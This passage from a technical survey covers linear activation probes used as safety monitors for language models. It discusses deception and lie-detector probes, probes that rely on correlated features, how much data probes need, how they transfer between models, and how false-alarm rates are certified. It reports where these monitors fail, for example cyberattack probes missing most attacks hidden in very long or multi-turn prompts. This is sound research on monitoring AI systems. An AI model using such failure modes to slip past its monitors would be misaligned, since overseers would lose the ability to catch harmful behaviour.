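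The number of projections needed to erase a concept is also a poor measure of how many dimensions it occupies. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) points out that an invertible linear change of coordinates preserves all the information and every linear score but changes the angles between directions. Rescaling can therefore change the number of projections needed to erase the same concept.

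### Balanced and paired data

The simplest remedy is to choose training data that violate the lemma's second assumption. Kumar and colleagues recommend counterfactual pairs, in which someone edits a text to break the correlation without changing the rest of its meaning. They propose this for training the main classifier, but it also works for probes.

In an ideal set of pairs, each example has a partner with the same z_m, the opposite label and the opposite z_p. Reversing the sign of every weight on z_m swaps the margins of the two examples in each pair, so the smallest margin over the dataset stays the same. Because there is only one max-margin direction, its weights on z_m must be zero. The difference-in-means probe also gives z_m zero weight, but it only requires partners to have the same z_m and opposite labels, because anything they share cancels when the class means are subtracted.

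Real pairs usually differ in more than the concept. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the two halves of each deception pair contain the same partial statement, but one follows an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be deceptive. The wording of the statement cancels, but any effects of the instruction besides honesty or deception remain. For sycophancy, the researchers deliberately included non-sycophantic examples in which the model agrees with a user who is right. These make up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, and a probe that detects only agreement misclassifies them.

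A researcher who has labels for the suspected feature can also measure how much a probe depends on it. Kumar and colleagues test two probes on the examples that break the correlation. They divide the original probe's accuracy by that of a probe trained with the suspected feature held fixed, and the score is how far this ratio is from 1. If the two accuracies are 63% and 90%, the score is 0.3. On their synthetic data, the score correlated at 0.83 or more with the effect of directly editing the feature in the text.

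### How much the extra weight matters

The lemma guarantees only that the weight is not zero. If the second coordinate in the example were 0.01y, its relative weight would be 0.01, and the coordinate would have to pass −100y to change a prediction. A non-zero weight may also be useful, as in the earlier "cat" and "happy" example, where it cancels interference.

But in a wide layer, many small weights can add up. Suppose the concept coordinate is y and each of the other 4,095 activations is 0.02y. The max-margin probe gives each of them only a fiftieth of the concept coordinate's weight, yet together they contribute about 62% of the score. If they all change sign but keep the same magnitudes, every prediction is wrong.

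Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues estimated the combined effect in an image classifier, ResNet-50. They trained probes for 148 types of object on 50 images with the object and 50 without, and every training set was linearly separable. For each object they then trained a second probe whose "positive" examples were images without the object that the first probe had misclassified. These second probes detected the objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The mean cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62. These results probably overstate the reliance on correlated features, because choosing images with high scores on the first probe pushes the second probe towards the first probe's direction.

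In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation between concepts to test probes on language models. They generated about 382,000 sentences with known sentiment, topic, tense and voice, and made pairs such as positive sentiment and science increasingly correlated in the training data. Logistic probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B tracked their own concepts equally well up to a correlation of about 0.5, and then got worse. The paper notes that, in principle, a couple of examples with one concept but not the other can be enough to distinguish the two. That is enough for the max-margin probe in the example, but real probes apparently need more such exceptions.

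The effect can be much larger when the model represents the correlated feature strongly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested earlier linear probes for truth and deception on Llama-3.3-70B. In ordinary training data, a true answer usually also complies with the instructions. They reversed this correlation by asking for an answer in square brackets, then supplying the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Eight of the nine probe variants had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. The ninth reached 0.96 but scored 0.00 on another of the paper's tests.

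The probe with the largest training set, almost 130,000 responses, scored lowest. Those responses were paired under identical prompts, so the probe couldn't use the prompt to distinguish them, but truth was still correlated with compliance.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a logistic probe on a mixture in which a third of the examples came with an instruction to answer incorrectly. It scored 1.00 on the compliance test, compared with 0.11 for the most similar earlier probe, which lacked these examples and one of the three topics. This is good evidence that exceptions in the training data can remove a known correlation.

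Correlations that nobody has thought to test are harder to guard against. *Position* (2026) reports that existing deception probes often raise false alarms on harmless sarcasm and recitation. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier lie detectors scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known correlated features. But its AUROC was only 0.17 at distinguishing true answers from false ones when the model was playing a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther.

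## Probes in use: sample sizes, coverage and shifted data

Probes often do well with far fewer examples than the general bounds require, then fail on data that differ from their training set. Recent studies have measured both effects. Theory explains much of what they found, but a researcher cannot use it to predict from unlabelled data alone whether a probe will keep working.

### Learning curves for three concepts

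Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how many synthetic conversations a monitoring probe needs for each of three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply would harm a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. The tests used 6,462 conversations from fourteen distributions: four for each of the first two concepts and six for instruction following. One high-stakes distribution consists of doctor–patient dialogues, and one instruction-following distribution consists of answers that either follow or contradict a supplied document.

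The main probe read layer 32 of Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT. The probe scored every token with a linear function and then took a softmax-weighted average of the scores, so it was not quite linear. Checkervarty trained it on 10 to 590 examples, with eight random draws at each size, and repeated the main experiments on three smaller models.

A learning curve counts as saturated once no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 AUROC. When the prompts given to the generating models described the test distributions, high-stakes probes saturated at 110 to 170 examples and harmful-reply probes at 110 to 350. No instruction-following probe saturated below 350 examples, and two of the four were still improving at 590. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes probes and 0.055 for harmful-reply probes, but by 0.076 to 0.208 for instruction-following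 probes.

Dimension-based bounds would require millions of examples for a layer this wide. The published sample sizes leave out the 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations per concept, drawn from the same sources as the test data, that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training. A team with only 110 labels could not set aside that many. A second experiment avoided the problem by training on real conversations and using synthetic ones to decide when to stop. Instruction following again needed the most data. With 80 examples, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.90 for high-stakes situations and 0.93 for harmful replies.

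#### The half-gain size

To compare the curves on one scale, Checkervarty fitted each with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (m/n)^k),

where A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k is its steepness. At n = m the probe has made half of its total gain, so m is the half-gain size. Its median was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

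At the half-gain size m, a probe that starts at chance and approaches an AUROC of 0.96 has reached only 0.73, so m is not a recommended training size. If k is 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as many examples, or about 200 when m is 22 and 1,500 when m is 164.

The estimates of m are also imprecise. For a third of the curves, the 95% interval spans more than a factor of ten. Even so, the test distribution explained 42% to 45% of the variance in log m, and its concept accounted for most of that. The generating model, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%.

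### Coverage of different kinds of conversation

Instruction following has six test distributions instead of four, so a mixed training set contains fewer examples of each kind. To test whether this explained the difference, Checkervarty labelled every training example with the test distribution it matched. For each test distribution, Checkervarty then compared probes trained on only the matching examples, only the non-matching examples, and the whole set.

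For real data, the table gives medians over the test distributions. For synthetic data, the half-gain sizes, ratios and gains are medians over pairs of a generating model and a test distribution. Each ratio is the half-gain size for the whole set divided by the half-gain size for matching examples. The table gives the median of these ratios, which differs from the ratio of the two medians beside it. The transfer AUROC is for probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the other kinds in the same set.

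| Concept and data | Half-gain size, matching kind | Half-gain size, whole set | Ratio | Gain kept without the matching kind | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, synthetic | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Instruction, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 51% | 0.59 |
| Harmful reply, synthetic | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Harmful reply, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 76% | 0.75 |
| High-stakes, synthetic | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 95% | 0.98 |
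| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.87 |

With synthetic data, 7 to 11 matching examples gave half the gain for every concept, so one kind of instruction conversation is barely harder to learn than one kind of high-stakes conversation. The main difference is that a high-stakes probe learns almost as much from other kinds of conversation, whereas an instruction probe needs examples of each kind. Instruction following takes more examples than the other concepts to reach half the gain, and on a log scale the need to cover each kind accounts for 79% of that difference with synthetic data and 66% with real data.

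The difference-in-means probe shows why the ratio should lie between 1 and the number of kinds, K. Suppose the class means are a distance D apart for every kind, and the K directions between them are perpendicular to each other. In an equal mixture, the difference between the class means is the average of these K vectors, so its squared length is D²/K. The estimation error still depends on the total number of examples, so it takes K times as many examples to match the signal-to-noise ratio of a single kind. If all kinds share one direction, the average keeps its full length, no extra examples are needed, and the ratio is 1.

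Checkervarty draws a straight line between these two extremes to estimate the ratio from the transfer AUROC:

ratio ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − transfer AUROC).

For real instruction data this gives 5.1. Multiplying that by 17 examples per kind gives a predicted half-gain size of 87, close to the measured 75. For synthetic data the same calculation gives about 33, but the measured value is 117. A team with only synthetic conversations could therefore seriously underestimate how many it needs.

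The synthetic ratios have another weakness. For instruction following, the curves for matching examples approach an AUROC of 0.84, while those for the whole set approach 0.97. Half the gain therefore comes from the whole set's higher limit, which inflates the ratio. With real data, both curves approach 1.00 and the ratio is still 4.7, so the main conclusion does not depend on this difference.

Comparing directions would not have shown which concepts transfer, because the mean differences for different kinds of conversation were about equally close to perpendicular for all three concepts. A probe can still transfer when the directions overlap only slightly, if the classes are far apart. For example, if every direction has variance 1 and the class means are 10 apart, a probe for one kind of conversation has an AUROC above 0.95 on another kind even if the cosine between their directions is only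 0.24.

### A handful of positive examples

A developer who wants to detect a rare behaviour may have thousands of ordinary conversations but only a few positive examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, by Tyagi and Heimersheim, compares training probes on 1 to 10 positives with an equal number of negatives and training them on the same positives with all the available negatives. The full set had 1,750 negatives for detecting spam emails and 340 for detecting answers in which a model contradicts its own belief under pressure.

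The extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty for the five types of probe with the highest AUROC, not all of which were linear. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

Both results fit the theory of the difference-in-means probe. The squared error of its direction is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. This sum is 0.4 for five of each, and just over 0.2 for five positives and 1,750 negatives. Ten of each would also give 0.2, so adding unlimited negatives to a balanced dataset helps at most as much as doubling it. Suppose the class means are 3 apart and the activations have variance 1 in each of 100 directions and almost none in the rest. Adding unlimited negatives to a balanced dataset then raises the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88 with five positives, but only from 0.973 to 0.978 with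 100.

Extra negatives add no new kinds of positive example to the training data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model raised AUROC by 0.026 on emails, but increasing them ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, so they added little coverage.

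### A bound for shifted data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a bound for classifiers used on a different distribution from the one they were trained on. The training distribution is called the source and the new one the target. For every linear probe f,

target error of f ≤ source error of f + discrepancy + λ.

The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all pairs of linear probes, between how often the two probes disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single linear probe can achieve.

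The proof compares f with f\*, the probe that achieves this lowest sum. Wherever f is wrong on the target, either f\* is wrong too or the two probes disagree. The share of the target on which they disagree is at most the share of the source on which they disagree, plus the discrepancy. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

#### Why λ needs target labels

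A researcher can estimate the source error from source labels and the discrepancy from unlabelled activations, but λ also depends on the target labels. Suppose the source and target activations have the same distribution, with half the examples at +1 and half at −1 along one direction, and that in the source the examples at +1 are positive and the rest negative. If the target labels follow the same rule, λ is 0. If they are reversed, every probe's source and target errors sum to 1, so λ is 1. The source labels and all the activations are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two.

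When some target labels are available, it is usually better to test the existing probe on them than to use them to estimate λ. Estimating λ requires fitting a new probe to the source and target data together, and in a wide layer a linear probe can fit a few hundred labels perfectly even if the true λ is large. Testing an existing probe on held-out labels avoids this problem.

The discrepancy is often too large for the bound to be useful. If a linear classifier can perfectly distinguish source examples from target examples, the discrepancy is 1, because that classifier and a probe that always answers "source" agree on every source example and disagree on every target example. Emails and text messages are probably about this easy to tell apart, so the bound would be vacuous even for a spam probe that worked perfectly on both.

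#### Small samples and large shifts

The difference-in-means formula shows more directly why 80 examples can be enough on one distribution while a million fail on another. More source data reduces the random error in the probe's direction but does not turn it towards the target's direction. Suppose again that 100 directions each have variance 1, and that the class means are 4 apart in both source and target, but along directions 60 degrees apart. A probe trained on 80 source examples has an AUROC of 0.99 on the source and 0.89 on the target. Unlimited source examples raise the target AUROC only to 0.92. If the two directions are perpendicular, the target AUROC stays at 0.5 however many source examples there are.

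### Long and multi-turn conversations in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They tested the probes on new examples of both, and on prompts of up to about a million tokens with an attack request next to or between whole code repositories. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts, 63.3% in multi-turn conversations and 99.1% in the long prompts.

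Averaging scores across tokens can explain the failure on long prompts. Suppose the tokens of an attack request score +10, other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. A prompt with 100 attack tokens and 100 others has an average score of 4.5. With 900,000 others, the average is about −1. More short training examples would not solve this, because harmful tokens make up a much smaller share of a long prompt.

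Another probe used weights trained in the same way but took the highest value of a running average over the tokens. It missed only 1.7% of long attacks and 5.4% of multi-turn attacks, which suggests that the learned direction still worked. But it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. If each stretch of text has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a prompt with 90,000 independent stretches has about a 9% chance.

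Kramár and colleagues selected a more complex probe that uses attention to weight the tokens within short windows and takes the highest window score. Although trained only on shorter text, it missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much.

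The selected probe still missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, and even the large language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 13.5%. The training data included multi-turn attacks, but the test conversations came from a different distribution. Training a probe on examples from a broad category therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work across the whole category.

### Uncertainty probes on other datasets and tasks

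Probes can also fail on prompts of ordinary length. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers are correct. Each probe had 1,800 training examples, which came from the test dataset, from other datasets for the same task, from a different task, or from a mixture of nine other datasets.

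Each probe's score measures how much the average quality of the answers improved after discarding those the probe marked as least reliable. A score of 1 is the best possible and 0 is chance. The most robust probe tested was a small neural network on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On short answers, it scored 0.63 after training on the test dataset, 0.46 after training on the mixture and 0.35 after training on several summarisation datasets. The probability that the model assigns to its own answer, which requires no training labels, scored 0.57. On longer answers, the probe scored 0.32 after training on the test dataset but only 0.03 after training on the mixture.

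Quadrupling the training data to 7,200 examples hardly reduced the gap, so a shortage of examples was not the main problem. Averaged over three datasets, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.62 with training data from the test dataset, from 0.36 to 0.40 with the mixture, and from 0.30 to 0.32 with data from a different task.

Stacey and colleagues point out that linear probes still did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the activations contained information about correctness. The relationship between the two seemed to change from one dataset to another, however. This does not determine the best joint error λ, because each dataset can have a good probe without any one probe working for all of them. Ying and colleagues found a single truth direction that worked across their domains, so λ was small there even though probes trained on narrower data failed.

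The fitting method also affected how well linear probes transferred. When the training data came from the same dataset as the test data, a linear probe scored 0.52 with gradient descent and 0.39 with an exact least-squares formula. After training on a different task, the scores were 0.26 and 0.05. The two models studied have 4,096 and 3,584 activations per layer, so with 1,800 examples least squares can fit every training label exactly by relying on directions with little variance. Gradient descent learns those directions slowly, which may explain why it did better.

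Some of the apparent failure on longer answers came from the labels. On a set of biomedical questions, the score after training on the mixture was 0.04 when Stacey and colleagues used an automatic measure of factual consistency as the label. It rose to 0.31 when they used GPT-5's judgements of correctness instead, for both training and testing.

### Moving a probe to another model

Updating a model changes its activations even if the inputs stay the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model trained on text generated by the larger DeepSeek-R1. The training data was XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe questions contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question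 about ending a computer process.

In the successors, the difference between the mean representations of unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out types of XSTest prompt. It changed by −0.015 to +0.053 on separate prompts from OR-Bench, which also contains harmful requests and harmless ones that seem alarming.

Rotations of this size should have only a modest effect. If both classes are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, a probe rotated by θ from the best direction keeps cos θ of the separation between the classes. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.87. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, consistently more than this formula predicts. Part of the rotation may be perpendicular to the probe's weights, and that part would not affect the scores.

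Transferring a probe between unrelated models requires an extra step, because their activations do not share coordinates. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 unlabelled sentences through pairs of models, found the rotation that best matched one model's activations to the other's, and used it to move the probe. Across 30 pairs of models, difference-in-means probes kept roughly 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC for properties of the prompt, such as whether it was unsafe, and about 86% for the truthfulness of statements.

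Difference-in-means probes transferred to other models at least as well as logistic probes on these tasks, even when the logistic probe was better on its original model. One reason is that high-variance directions matched much better across models than low-variance directions, and logistic probes relied more on the low-variance ones.

Transfer was worse for sycophancy, where the label recorded whether the model changed its own answer to agree with the user. The AUROC of difference-in-means probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Two models can respond differently to the same prompt, so the correct label can change even when the activations match perfectly. This increases λ, and no rotation can correct for it. Over all 300 prompts, Alpman and Altun attributed 31% of the drop to these disagreements and 69% to a poorer match between the directions. On a shared subset of the prompts, disagreements accounted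 for 98% of the drop.

### Thresholds and low false-alarm rates

A probe's threshold can stop working even when its AUROC stays stable. Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On OR-Bench, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts. The false-alarm rate also varied with the model. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

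Recalibrating the threshold requires harmless examples from the distribution where the monitor will run. Alpman and Altun chose a threshold that flagged 5% of one set of harmless prompts, but it flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. After they reset the threshold using half of those XSTest prompts, it flagged about 5% of the other half.

That success follows from exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the calibration and test examples is equally probable. A new harmless prompt is then equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking of scores, so it exceeds the top 5% mark about 5% of the time. This false-alarm guarantee holds for every scoring function, even one that can't separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones, so it doesn't extend to how many unsafe prompts the monitor catches. At the recalibrated threshold, transferred difference-in-means probes caught 81% of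 unsafe prompts and logistic probes 51%.

#### Zero false alarms in 3,000 examples

A monitor that screens millions of conversations needs a much lower false-alarm rate than 5%. If the true rate is p, the probability of no false alarms in n independent negatives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a probe raises no false alarms on 3,000 negatives, its false-alarm rate is at most about 0.1% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 negatives, again with no false alarms. Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative for rare errors, would give a looser limit of 2.2% for 3,000 negatives.

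Alpman and Altun report no false alarms for their transferred probes on 100 harmless prompts containing suspicious words. If those prompts are a random sample, then by the same rule the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

The operator can even set the threshold just above the highest of the 3,000 scores, so that none of those examples causes a false alarm. The 0.1% limit still holds if the operator fits the probe on other data, because for continuous scores the probability that more than a share p of all negatives score above the highest of n is also (1 − p)ⁿ. Using the same 3,000 negatives to choose the best of 100 probes raises the limit to about 0.25%.

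As with matched pairs, a group of near-duplicates counts as roughly one example. If the 3,000 negatives are three nearly identical messages from each of 1,000 users, the limit is 0.3%. The negatives must also come from the traffic that the monitor will screen, because a limit calculated from short prompts is not guaranteed to hold for million-token ones.

Even a certified false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be too high when attacks are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and the monitor catches 90% of them, only about 8% of its alarms are real at that rate. Certifying a low miss rate is harder, because the same rule applies to positive examples, which are scarce. A monitor that catches all 30 attacks available for testing could still miss up to 9.5% of attacks from the same source.
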